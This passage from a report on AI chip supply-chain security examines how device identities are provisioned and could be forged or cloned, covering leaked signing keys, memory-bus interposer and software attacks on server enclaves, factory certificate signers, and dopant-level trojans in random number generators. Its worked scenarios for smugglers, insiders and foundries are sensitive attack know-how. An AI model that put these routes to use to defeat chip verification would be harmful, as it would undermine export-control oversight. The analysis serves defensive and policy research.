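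Physical presence proves that there is an object in the HSM's socket, but not that the object is a genuine chip. The registry has no record of a new chip's identifier, so it can check only for repeats. A programmable look-alike could in principle present a different identifier each time it was inserted. To detect this, the vendor would have to compare registrations with production counts, or give the HSM a way to recognize genuine chips.

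AI accelerators also first receive power as part of a wafer, before a single die can be enclosed. The HSM could enclose the chip at final test, but the company that did wafer sort would already have had access to the powered die. A vendor could instead enclose the whole wafer-sort machine, but it would then be running a secure facility, which provisioning on an untrusted floor was supposed to make unnecessary.

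### Flashbots: inspection by outsiders

The same gap affects trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that run a program out of reach of the computer's owner. Users send them encrypted data and rely on a signed report that the right program is running. *ZTEE*, a post by Flashbots, a research group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, notes that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip between the foundry and its buyer. It identifies two obvious holes: one of these parties may have kept a copy of the chip's key, or the service that vouches for the chip may issue a false certificate. In either case, a user could send private data to someone who decrypts it.

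Flashbots rejects keys made outside the chip, since whoever makes one can keep a copy. It prefers combining an on-chip random number generator with a physical unclonable function (PUF), and generating the key as late as possible, perhaps only when the chip reaches an inspector or its operator. Companies that handled the chip earlier then have no key to copy. But generating the key late doesn't show that it belongs to a genuine chip, so somebody still has to examine the hardware.

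The post therefore proposes that sellers list their chips in a public registry and send them to inspectors chosen at random. The inspectors publish signed results, and other inspectors recheck a random sample of the chips that passed. Buyers also receive chips at random, so a dishonest manufacturer can't direct a compromised chip to a particular target. Under this scheme, buyers no longer have to trust one company, but they do have to trust that enough inspectors are honest.

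The scheme also needs a way to inspect a finished chip without destroying it. Flashbots' most promising candidate is infrared imaging through the back of the chip, which can reveal large changes in the layout but not the wiring in the deeper metal layers. The back must be exposed, which rules out some coatings that protect chips against tampering. Flashbots presents the scheme as a starting point for research and argues that cheating is irrational as long as the consequences of being caught outweigh the reward. That may be enough to protect a cryptocurrency wallet, but a government trying to hide a data center from an arms-control agreement might accept much worse consequences.

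## The view that leaked keys and attacks on finished chips matter more

Stealing keys or attacking finished chips may be easier than starting at the factory, as both earlier views assume an attacker would. Vendors and their partners often keep secret keys on ordinary computers, where a thief who breaks into the network can copy them from another country. Anyone can also buy a finished processor and attack it for as long as he likes. Corrupting a test house requires recruiting people who work there, any of whom might reveal the plan. If the easier routes work, the vendor's offices and the chip's own defenses deserve attention before the test floor.

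This view is largely an inference from the record of incidents. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier comes closest to stating it in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys*, written in February 2015 about a reported theft of SIM card keys. He wrote that the US National Security Agency (NSA) "does like to steal keys where it can", but he did not compare stealing keys with corrupting a factory.

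### Which stolen keys can create an identity

Most of the publicly known leaked keys sign firmware or drivers. A computer checks the signature before it runs the software, so a thief with the key can make malicious software pass the check. The thief can't use that key to clone or forge a chip identity, because doing so requires a device key or the use of the key that signs device certificates.

A stolen firmware-signing key can still compromise a chip's identity if it signs the code that runs in the root of trust. The thief could load their own program onto a chip they have bought, and that program might read out the device key or report false measurements. The key that signs OpenTitan's personalization software poses the same risk during provisioning. The keys that have leaked since 2022 mostly protect Windows and PC startup, and nobody has shown that they give this kind of access.

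### Leaks from vendors and board makers, 2022 to 2025

In early 2022, the group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and released 20 gigabytes of what it claimed was a terabyte of stolen data. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the files included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, valid from 2011 to 2014 and from 2015 to 2018. Within days, at least two programs that carried Nvidia's signature but were not written by Nvidia appeared in VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious files.

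The certificates had expired, but that gave little protection. According to Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022), Windows still accepted drivers signed with certain certificates from before July 29, 2015, and the older Nvidia certificate met that rule. Bill Demirkapi, a researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, said that Windows accepted both Nvidia certificates. A consultant in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected Microsoft to add them to its revocation list, and administrators could block them sooner with their own policy. There is no count of affected products because the danger was to Windows computers in general, not to Nvidia's chips.

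Lapsus$ took proprietary source code, but there is no public sign that it obtained a key that signs device certificates. Design files can also contain secrets. If a vendor wires the same HMAC key into every chip of a model, as some Caliptra vendors probably do, a thief could find the key in the vendor's copy of the design without access to the foundry.

Several later leaks involved Boot Guard, an Intel processor feature that checks a computer's startup firmware. The computer's manufacturer signs the firmware, and the machine's fuses hold a hash that ties it to the manufacturer's key. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) counts the products affected by three Boot Guard leaks. Matrosov and Pagani work at Binarly, a firmware security company that also documented PKfail, which involves a different key.

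| Leak | What became public | How | Products affected | Could the maker replace the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC/FC, October 2022 | Five Boot Guard keys and one key for a sensor controller | A GitHub user posted 6 GB of firmware files, by mistake or on purpose | 47 from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel | Not easily for Boot Guard, because of the fuses |
| MSI, April 2023 | Four Boot Guard keys, 27 firmware-signing keys and one Intel OEM key | A ransomware group released a 1.5 TB archive | 116, 57 and 14 respectively | Not easily for Boot Guard |
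| PKfail, disclosed July 2024 | One test key for Secure Boot | A contractor's source code appeared on GitHub | Almost 900 models with this or a similar test key | Yes, with a firmware update or a special tool |
| Clevo, early 2025 | Two Boot Guard keys | They were inside a firmware update package | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices | Not easily |

PKfail began with a test key in the reference version of the startup firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies to computer makers. The key was a "platform key", the master key of the PC feature Secure Boot. It was labeled "DO NOT TRUST", and AMI expected each manufacturer to replace it, but many did not. Binarly found 22 such keys in more than 10 percent of the firmware images it scanned, the oldest from May 2012.

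The private half of one of them was in a GitHub repository from January 2023, in a file with a four-character password. AMI had the last copies on GitHub taken down that June, according to slides from the security conference LABScon (2024), but by then the Internet Archive had a copy. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to software flaws, directed owners to firmware updates and to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the key. Owners sent Binarly more than 10,000 firmware images to check. TechSpot reported that 791 of them had an untrusted key, and that Binarly had found such keys in cash machines and voting machines.

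Except for Nvidia, the companies that lost these keys were on the manufacturing side. MSI, LC/FC and Clevo make boards or whole computers, and Binarly suspects that an employee of a contract manufacturer posted the AMI key. After the MSI leak, Intel stressed that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys and that these "are not Intel signing keys", according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. The record supports the claim that keys leak through repositories, ransomware and careless packaging more often than through tampering on a production line, but it does not support treating suppliers as a lesser concern than the vendor's own offices.

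### The reported theft of SIM keys from Gemalto

Every SIM card contains a secret key, and the mobile operator keeps a copy so that its network can recognize the card and encrypt calls. Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM maker, provisioned cards by injection, loading the keys at "personalization centers" and sending the copies to the operators.

On February 19, 2015, The Intercept published documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden describing how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into the network of the SIM maker Gemalto and stole keys. Muckraker Farm's *The Great SIM Heist* (2015), which reprints parts of The Intercept's article, says that GCHQ searched employees' emails for people with access to the key-generating systems. GCHQ also automated the collection of keys from intercepted emails and file transfers, and gathered millions of keys in three months of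 2010. The documents mention operations against Gemalto's personalization centers and other SIM makers.

Six days later, Gemalto (2015) conceded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened" but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. The company had detected two sophisticated intrusions in June and July 2010 but had been unable to identify the attackers. It said the intrusions reached only its office networks, where it stored no SIM keys. The keys were exposed mainly in transit to operators, and by 2010 Gemalto normally sent them through a secure transfer system.

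Gemalto also disputed the scale of its role. Only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one GCHQ table came from SIM suppliers. The documents report 300,000 keys stolen from a Somali operator to which Gemalto had never sold a card. Any stolen keys would have exposed only calls on old 2G networks, where most customers in the targeted countries had prepaid cards that lasted three to six months.

Gemalto had an obvious interest in giving this account and produced it quickly, but one of its points draws on the agencies' own documents. According to those documents, the method "failed to produce results against Pakistani networks". Gemalto says it was using its secure transfer system with Pakistani operators at the time. If so, encrypting the keys in transit was enough to stop this method.

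The Gemalto case supports this view because two of the world's best-resourced intelligence agencies took keys from a network and, as far as the documents show, did not need to alter any chips. Gemalto attributes their choice to the difficulty of attacking large numbers of cards one at a time. That explanation also counts against the idea that spies would prefer to extract keys from finished chips, at least when they want millions of keys.

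The Gemalto case also counts against the view because Gemalto was doing the kind of work an AI chip vendor may hand to a test house. The keys could be stolen because equipment outside the SIM card had generated them and the mobile operator needed a copy. An AI chip that generates its own device key avoids this, since the verifier needs only the public key. The vendor would still have other secrets to protect at its provisioning sites, such as HSM access tokens and wafer authentication secrets like OpenTitan's.

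### Keys extracted from finished server processors

In October 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, on the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD server processors. Cloud customers use these protected areas when they don't want to trust the company that runs the server. All three attacks require physical access to the server.

The attacker places an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail record the encrypted traffic that passes through it. The affected processors always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, so an attacker can learn to recognize particular values without breaking the encryption. Battering RAM instead redirects memory addresses, which lets the attacker read and change protected data. Keysight (2025) puts the price of the interposers for WireTap and Battering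 RAM at $50 to $1,000.

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the WireTap attack to extract an Intel machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers' statement that a hacker with the key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". SGX is one of Intel's trusted execution technologies.

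WireTap worked on an older type of server memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the current type, DDR5, for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The researchers extracted the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to certify its own attestation keys. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report, even when the protection it described was not in use. On AMD's newest processors they recovered the signing key of a program in a protected virtual machine, which is a lesser result because that key is not the processor's identity.

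In the Intel case, the attackers cloned an identity. They could make up the contents of a report, but every report was still tied to the certificate of the machine they had opened. They could not create certificates for machines that did not exist.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the memory encryption. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel mentioned an integrity feature on newer processors that helps against Battering RAM's method. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

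Intel also advises finding out who has physical control of a machine, which its owner can show by identifying the platform certificates he holds. Chuang and colleagues note that some blockchain projects now check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only processors on a list. These measures work for a customer who trusts the data center. Under export controls, though, the data center's operator may be the suspect, and he can open the server whenever he likes. The vendors' threat model therefore excludes the attacker a government would worry about most.

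TEE.fail also affected GPUs, though Chuang and colleagues did not extract a GPU's device key. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, then ran the work without protection. This worked because Nvidia's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, according to aggregoctt's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a copy of a news article. The trick would be less useful against a timed location check, because the real GPU would still have to be close enough to answer in time.

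An attacker can sometimes extract a chip's secrets without opening the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, run with full control of the server. AMD derives the attestation key from this secret and the firmware version, so that a server with old, flawed firmware can't pass as an updated one. With the root secret, an attacker can compute the key for any version. Shen and Qin reported the two parts of their attack to AMD in January and April 2026 and have since published working code. They also cite work from 2021 that obtained such secrets from three generations of AMD chips by disturbing the supply voltage.

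The Milan result is the strongest technical support for this view. The attack did not depend on how the secret got into the chip's fuses, so a chip that had generated its secret in an honest factory would have been equally exposed.

It is less clear how far the results carry over to AI accelerators. None of this work extracted an accelerator's device key. A memory-slot interposer does not fit a Blackwell GPU because the GPU's high-bandwidth memory is inside the package. A well-designed root of trust also would not put its device key in that memory. The software attack exploited flaws specific to one AMD generation. But Intel and AMD have worked on these protections for years, and there is no obvious reason to expect GPU vendors to make fewer mistakes.

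If someone found a way to extract keys from GPUs, it would suit a smuggler well. Suppose he buys 1,000 GPUs legally and wants to move them abroad while a registry still shows them at the declared site. He could copy the 1,000 identities he needs from the chips he already has. If each GPU took the 45 minutes that WireTap takes per machine, one set of equipment would finish in 750 hours, about a month. He could leave the keys on ordinary computers at the declared site and make sure the real chips never answered a query, so no identity would appear twice. Corrupting a test house would gain him nothing more, though it would help someone who needed identities for more chips than he had.

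### How much the incident record can show

Leaks and laboratory attacks are much more likely to become public than a forgery at a factory. Lapsus$ and the group that attacked MSI published what they stole. Binarly can find leaked firmware keys by scanning files that anyone can download. University researchers can buy a server processor more easily than they can get access to a commercial test floor. A forger who worked there would have reason to keep quiet, and a scan of the forged certificates would show nothing wrong.

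The lack of publicly known factory forgeries is weak evidence that none occurred if each had little chance of becoming public, and nobody has measured that chance. Suppose insiders had carried out twelve separate forgeries, each with a 1 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that the public would know of none is 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 89 percent, compared with 100 percent if there had been no forgeries. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish the two cases. If each forgery had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of a clean record would fall to 1 in 4,096, and the absence of known cases would be strong evidence.

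The cases above suggest that the chance of detection could be low. The operation against Gemalto took place in 2010 and 2011 and became public only in 2015, because of Snowden, although Gemalto had noticed intrusions at the time. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes The Intercept as saying that intelligence agencies with stolen keys can listen in while "leaving no trace on the wireless provider's network". PKfail lasted twelve years even though the test keys carried warnings in plain English. Outsiders found the flawed key generation in Infineon's chips because it left a pattern in the public keys, which a competent forger's keys would not have.

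Until recently, there was also little reason to forge a GPU's identity. Smugglers in 2023 faced no registry or location check, so they had no use for a corrupt test house or a key extracted from a GPU.

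## What AI chip vendors disclose about who creates and signs identities

An Nvidia GPU's exposure to a dishonest factory depends on how Nvidia provisions the GPU's device key and certificate. Nvidia's public documents explain at length how a customer can check a GPU's identity, but they contain far less about how the key is made and where the certificate is signed.

### The five certificates behind an H100

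Some of the best public detail about Nvidia's H100 comes from outside the company. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the chip's security system. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, attached one GPU to a protected virtual machine and intercepted calls in Nvidia's driver and verification tools, which let them extract the certificates that a GPU presents when a customer checks it.

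The certificate chain for an Nvidia GPU has five certificates. The first is the root certificate, which Nvidia signed with the root key. A model certificate and a provisioner certificate come next. The provisioner authority signs the fourth, the device identity certificate, which contains the public half of one GPU's device key. The GPU uses its device key to sign the fifth, which is for an attestation key. The GPU computes this attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign its reports.

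A verifier gets the attestation and device identity certificates from the GPU, and the other three certificates from Nvidia's driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root instead. It then checks the signatures and queries an Nvidia service to see whether any certificate has been revoked.

A forger would therefore target the provisioner authority. If he can get it to sign a public key that he generated on a laptop, he can make the attestation certificate and the reports himself, because they need only the device key.

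Gu and colleagues saw the certificates directly, but their account of the fused key relies more on Nvidia's patents and white papers because the firmware that handles the key is closed. They write that only SEC2, one of the GPU's security processors, can read the key, and that it enters the fuses "during silicon manufacturing". That phrase could mean wafer sort or final test, which may happen at different companies.

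### Where the GPU's device key comes from

Nvidia's most informative disclosure is in a July 2023 white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. Nertney (2023) writes that each H100 has its own private key burned into fuses, and that Nvidia keeps the public key but "all copies of these private keys are destroyed during the manufacturing process".

Nertney's sentence doesn't settle whether the key originated inside the chip, which the Open Compute Project specification asks companies to report. His mention of copies suggests that the key exists for a time outside the fuses, as it would if factory equipment generated and injected it. But a chip that generates its own key also holds a copy in memory while it burns the fuses, and Nertney may mean only that the chip erases that copy.

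If outside equipment generated the keys, deleting them later would not affect any copies a thief had already made. The customer would also have to trust that the deletion happened, since nobody can tell from a finished GPU whether another copy of its key exists.

The August 2025 edition, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), also covers Blackwell but is less informative. It refers only to "the key fused onto the GPU". It omits the entire attestation section, which had contained the sentence about destroyed copies, so the absence of that sentence is poor evidence that Nvidia changed its practice. However, the new edition does not show that Blackwell keys are made the same way as H100 keys.

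The origin of an H100's device identity certificate is easier to trace than the origin of its key. According to Nertney, a customer can get the certificate from the GPU or from an Nvidia service that looks it up by an identifier embedded in the chip. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) explain in *Hopper Confidential Computing* that the driver builds the certificate from a public key in the GPU's EEPROM, a rewritable memory chip attached to it. The driver can't produce Nvidia's signature, so that is presumably stored as well.

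With this arrangement, the signer doesn't need to be near the die. Nvidia could collect public keys from the test floor and sign them at a distant site, as Intel's service does. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* describes the H100-type identity as provisioned by Nvidia, with a certificate "created during manufacturing", which narrows down when the signing happens but not where.

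### Nvidia's signing authorities for manufacturing facilities

Nvidia is more specific about another part of its systems. A switch tray holds the chips that connect GPUs in a rack to one another, and each tray has a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates*, last updated in March 2026, lists the authorities behind the tray's identity:

| Level | Authority or key | What Nvidia discloses |
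|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity root | An Nvidia service stores and manages it |
| 2 | TPM identity authority | Nvidia keeps it at its headquarters |
| 3 | Provisioning facility authority | It directly certifies devices, and each manufacturing facility has multiple instances |
| 4 | Initial attestation key | Its private half is in the tray's TPM and signs attestation reports |

Nvidia places the authority above the facility signing authorities at headquarters. The contrast suggests that the facility authorities are on or near the production lines, although an authority "for" a facility could be somewhere else. A local authority would let a line continue signing if its connection to Nvidia failed. It may also let someone at the site request a certificate that chains to an Nvidia root.

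Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* offers certificates for what appears to be the same chain, though the names differ. It lists four third-level authorities for switch trays, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. Gaps in the numbering might mean there are others, or the numbers might encode a site or a production line. The list doesn't name any facility or operator, so an outsider can see which authority signed a tray's certificate but not where it was signed.

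The facility authority can check where a TPM's new attestation key is held, which it could not do with a blank GPU die. Each TPM arrives with an endorsement key that the TPM's manufacturer has certified. This key can only decrypt, and Nvidia says its purpose is to prove ownership of the TPM. Under the usual TPM procedure, a signer encrypts a random value so that the TPM will release it only if the new attestation key is in the same chip as the endorsement key. A key made on a laptop would fail this check. The signer therefore relies on the TPM manufacturer's certification of the endorsement key.

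Nvidia's page doesn't specify whether the facility authority performs this check before it signs. Even if it does, the check proves only that the key is in a genuine TPM. An insider might get a switch-tray certificate for a TPM bought elsewhere and soldered to other hardware. Relying on the TPM also means trusting its manufacturer, because the attestation key derives from the chip's endorsement hierarchy, a family of keys computed from a secret seed. Anyone who had kept a copy of the seed could recompute the key.

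Nvidia describes a similar pattern for its network chips but gives less detail about the signer. *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a network adapter with three upper certificates in its firmware image. Nvidia provisions a fourth, for the individual device, during manufacturing and stores it in write-protected memory. At startup the chip generates two more, which include hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware. *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes the same arrangement for a data-processing chip. Root-of-trust chips on Nvidia's boards also have certificates that lead to an Nvidia root.

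The H100's provisioner authority may not work like the switch trays' facility authority, although both sit directly above the device. Nvidia's list of products that this documentation covers includes no GPUs, only the sixth-generation NVLink switch chip, three ConnectX adapters and BlueField-3. GPU dies also go through different factories from switch trays. The provisioner authority might be at a test house, at a site that Nvidia controls, or at its headquarters.

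| Nvidia product | Who generates the device key | Who keeps a private copy | Where signing happens | What these documents leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | Unclear, though the mention of copies hints at outside equipment | Nobody after manufacturing, according to Nertney | At a provisioner authority of unknown location | Which company burns the fuses, on whose equipment, and what the signer checks |
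| Blackwell GPU | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Whether the 2023 account of the H100 still applies |
| Switch-tray TPM | The TPM derives it from its seed | Nobody, unless someone kept the seed | At an authority for the manufacturing facility | Which facilities, and whether the signer tests the endorsement key |
| ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but the certificate arrives during manufacturing | Who runs the authority that signs for each device |

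### What an insider can do with an on-site signer

Commercial production-line signers based on hardware security modules (HSMs) are simple to connect. Nexus' *Providing an HSM-based Factory Certificate Authority* (2025) advertises a system that issues factory certificates in response to signing requests sent through a standard web interface, and that needs no internet connection. Its HSM meets Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. That rating covers how well the HSM protects its keys but doesn't cover whether the signing requests are legitimate.

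If such a signer can produce 100 signatures a second and there are no other limits, an insider who can submit requests for an hour could get 360,000 certificates for his own keys. He never learns the signing key, so he can't make more once his access ends. He also can't create a new signing authority, because that needs a signature from the level above. But he can keep the certificates and sell or use them years later if they haven't expired or been revoked.

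A quota on signatures slows the insider down. Say a vendor orders 10,000 chips and authorizes 10,200 signatures, because some chips will fail after they receive their certificates and some requests will go wrong. The insider can forge up to 200 identities, minus whatever the real losses use up. If he takes more, some genuine chips will go without certificates, and the vendor is likely to ask why. With 50 such orders a year, he could still collect up to 10,000 identities, enough for a large data center, so keeping the margin tight matters more than merely having a quota.

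If factory staff can reset the quota counter, the quota limits only honest mistakes. A stronger arrangement keeps the counter inside the HSM and has the vendor raise the quota with a signed message for each order. The signer can then work offline, although the vendor won't see unusual requests until it receives the logs.

Authenticated requests can also help, depending on whether they authenticate the test machine or the chip. If each test machine has its own credentials, an intruder can't get certificates by plugging a laptop into the factory network. The insider can still get them through the machine he operates. To stop him, the signer needs proof that the request came from a chip, such as the integrity tags in OpenTitan and Caliptra, and the insider must not know the secret used to generate the tag. If a vendor combines chip-authenticated requests with a tight quota, the insider has to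 obtain that secret, and the quota still limits how many certificates he can get with it.

Controls on the chip are no substitute for controls on the signer. According to CHIPS Alliance documentation, Caliptra limits the rate of certificate operations and logs provisioning activity. These measures apply to certificates that someone reads from the chip or installs in it, and they do not affect a signer elsewhere in the factory. In the test and manufacturing states, the chip's certificate slots also accept a well-known credential so that engineers can test the feature.

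### The secrets that Intel and AMD keep

Intel and AMD show why a vendor might deliberately keep a copy of a chip's secret. Intel has described fusing two secrets into each processor that supports SGX. It generates the first, the root provisioning key, at its own offline facility, sends it to the factories and keeps a copy in a database so that it can later recognize the processor. The second, the root seal key, protects the customer's stored data, and Intel says it tries to erase all traces of this key from the production line.

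A customer's data is therefore better protected from Intel than the processor's identity is. Someone who stole the database could impersonate processors to Intel's provisioning service without going near a factory. This is the kind of theft to expect if the third view is right.

AMD's server processors sign attestations with a chip endorsement key that changes with the firmware version. AMD's online service supplies the matching certificate when a customer gives it the chip's identifier and the firmware version. It can do this even for firmware that AMD released after the chip was sold, without any message from the chip. AMD must therefore be able to compute the new public key itself, and probably keeps the chip's secret or something derived from it.

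Nvidia's H100 doesn't need this arrangement because its device key stays the same when the firmware changes, and the GPU itself certifies each new attestation key. Nvidia needs only the public key to verify the chip, so it can destroy any copies of the private key it has, which makes this design safer against theft from Nvidia's own records.

### Certificate policies

Certificate authorities often publish a certificate policy, which sets out who may request a certificate, what the authority checks before issuing one, and how it protects its keys. Nvidia has a "Certificate Policies" heading on the website of its Device Identity Services, which issues certificates for its devices. An older Nvidia menu, with a 2023 copyright date, has no such entry.

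Other industries give an idea of what a useful policy would cover. The Connectivity Standards Alliance (2024), which runs the Matter standard for smart-home devices, has published a policy that sets separate requirements for device certificates in generic modules and chips and lists appropriate and prohibited uses. ISO/TC 204, an international standards committee on transport systems, wants the policy for connected vehicles and roads to define how an authority validates the certificate request and the device's eligibility. Validation can rest on an audit, a manufacturer's declaration or an assessment by a registration authority, and the rules also cover the environment where enrollment takes place.

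These options would give a GPU buyer very different levels of assurance. If the provisioner authority relies on a declaration, a test house that invents a chip also supplies the evidence for it. An audit involves another party, but the auditor sees the line only at certain times, while the signer works every day. The most useful passage in a GPU policy would be the one on requests, which would specify what the provisioner authority must receive, besides the test house's word, before it accepts that a public key came from a real die.

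## Whether a foundry could weaken a chip's key generator unnoticed

If an accelerator generates its own device key, no machine at the test house holds that key, but the foundry still builds the circuit that generates it. A foundry that secretly limited the values this circuit can produce could work out the keys of finished chips from their certificates and clone their identities. Whether anyone would notice depends on how well the vendor can test the circuit and inspect the silicon.

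A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) presented an attack on a random number generator and noted that all known examples of such trojans came from academia. Most of the later evidence also comes from designs and laboratory experiments.

### How a chip turns noise into a key

The attack targeted a design based on the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In that generator, a circuit called the entropy source produces bits from electrical noise, and a health test checks that they vary enough. A conditioner combines many of these bits into a seed. Finally, the rate matcher uses the seed and the AES cipher to produce 128-bit random numbers.

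A root of trust forms its device secret from these numbers, then computes the device key and the public key from that secret. These computations are deterministic, so anyone who knows which numbers the generator can produce can search for the key that matches the chip's certificate. For Caliptra, they would also need the obfuscation key, which the foundry has because it is part of the design.

A sound generator can produce 2<sup>128</sup> values for a single number, far too many to try. A hidden restriction on those values could make the search feasible. AES would help to disguise the restriction because it turns inputs that differ in only a few bits into outputs that look unrelated, so a generator with few possible outputs can still appear random.

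### Changing the generator without changing its shape

Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon. The type of dopant determines whether a region conducts through negative or positive charges. In an extended version of *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker and colleagues describe how they swapped the dopant type in parts of a few transistors, so that a circuit element outputs a constant 1 or 0 whatever its input. The swap leaves the wires and the transistor outlines unchanged.

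They applied this to the rate matcher, which stores a 128-bit AES key and a 128-bit counter. Their change fixes the whole AES key and all but *n* bits of the counter. Someone who knows the fixed values then has only 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities to try for each random number. For *n* = 32, the change alters four of the 32 transistors in each of 224 one-bit storage elements, or 896 transistors in total.

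The altered generator would still pass three kinds of test:

- The health test checks the entropy source, which still works. The restriction comes later in the circuit.
- At power-up, a self-test feeds a known stream of bits through the generator and compares a 32-bit checksum of four outputs with a stored value. The altered outputs are wrong, but the attacker can simulate different fixed values until the checksum happens to match. That takes a few billion tries.
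- With *n* = 32, the output passed every test in NIST's suite for random numbers. A larger *n* would be even harder to detect.

Intel relied on the self-test because ordinary test ports might have exposed the generator's secrets. The roots of trust described earlier involve the same trade-off between secrecy and testing.

In this design study, Becker and colleagues used an open library of 45-nanometer circuit elements, not Intel's layout, and did not manufacture a chip. They thought the main practical obstacles would probably be understanding the design and learning how the manufacturer tests it. A foundry is well placed to overcome both. El Massad, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* that a foundry can recover a chip's logic gates from the layout. If the foundry also does wafer sort, it has the test program.

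The attack is harder if the chip needs a long secret. Caliptra's 512-bit secret would take four 128-bit numbers. Under light demand, the Intel generator takes a new seed after each number, so with *n* = 32 the four numbers could have 128 unpredictable bits in total, which is too many to search. To reduce the total to 32, the foundry would have to leave only 8 unpredictable bits in each number, and a generator with just 256 possible outputs would probably repeat one within about 20 tries. A generator that stretches one seed into all four numbers would be much easier to exploit.

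### Searching for a key with 32 unpredictable bits

If a hidden change leaves only 32 unpredictable bits in the entire device secret, a foundry that tries a million keys a second can check all 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) in about 72 minutes. It can compare each candidate with every certificate it has collected, so a single search recovers the keys of all the affected chips.

The vendor might notice that some of its chips have the same key. Among 100,000 chips there are about 5 billion pairs, each with a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching, so the vendor should expect about 1.2 matching pairs and has roughly a 69 percent chance of finding at least one. If it sells a million chips, the expected number rises to 116. Sound generators would practically never produce a match. The check requires only a registry of public keys, which the vendor should have anyway.

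A less drastic restriction escapes this check. With 48 unpredictable bits, the generator has about 281 trillion possible keys, and a million chips would produce only about 0.002 expected matches. A thousand computers, each trying a million keys a second, could still search all the keys in a little over three days. With 64 bits, the same search would take almost 600 years. The foundry could therefore choose a number of keys small enough to search but large enough that duplicates are unlikely to appear in the registry.

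The foundry could also avoid repeated keys by deriving each one from the chip's serial number with a secret formula. It would then not need to search for a key. But this would probably require new wiring or logic, which is easier to see than altered dopants.

The same arithmetic suggests a better test for a single chip, which is to look for repeated outputs. If each 128-bit output has only 32 unpredictable bits, 100,000 outputs (1.6 megabytes) should contain about 1.2 repeated pairs, and a million should contain about 116. A vendor that can read the generator's output could therefore detect the version that passed NIST's suite. With 64 unpredictable bits, the vendor would need about 5 billion outputs, or 80 gigabytes, to have an even chance of finding a repeat. The test can't be used on a root of trust that uses its generator once and never releases the output.

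### ROCA: weak keys in certified chips

Weak keys can also result from an honest mistake. In October 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw called ROCA in chips from the German company Infineon. The chips were used in smart cards and TPMs, many of which had passed security certification.

The fault was in a software library, not in the silicon or its random number generator. An RSA key requires two large prime numbers, and the library generated them with a shortcut that gave them all a similar structure, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. For common key lengths, an attacker with enough computing power could work out the private key from the public key alone.

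ROCA is evidence against relying on certification to find weak keys, because evaluators missed a flaw that affected large numbers of devices. Outsiders could find that flaw from a pattern in the public keys. The change that Becker and colleagues designed would leave no such pattern, because AES scrambles the restricted values before the chip uses them.

### Finding the changes under a microscope

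If tests of the output can't reveal a change, the vendor can cut open a chip and compare it with the layout. This destroys the chip, but one may be enough, because a change in the masks affects every die they print. The foundry could still use altered masks for only some wafers, so whether the vendor finds the change depends on how it samples finished chips.

In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed that a scanning electron microscope can reveal dopant changes, which Becker and colleagues had expected to be extremely difficult to see. Sugawara's team polished a chip down to the metal contacts that touch the transistors. The microscope's beam charges the surface, and contacts look brighter where the dopants beneath them let electrons flow back more easily. The team could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and underlying silicon,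 which was not possible with an optical microscope.

Their chip used an old 180-nanometer process and contained circuits designed to hide their function from competitors with the same dopant technique, not the altered Intel generator. The method also takes more work than inspecting a metal layer, because distinguishing all four combinations can require 16 times as many images.

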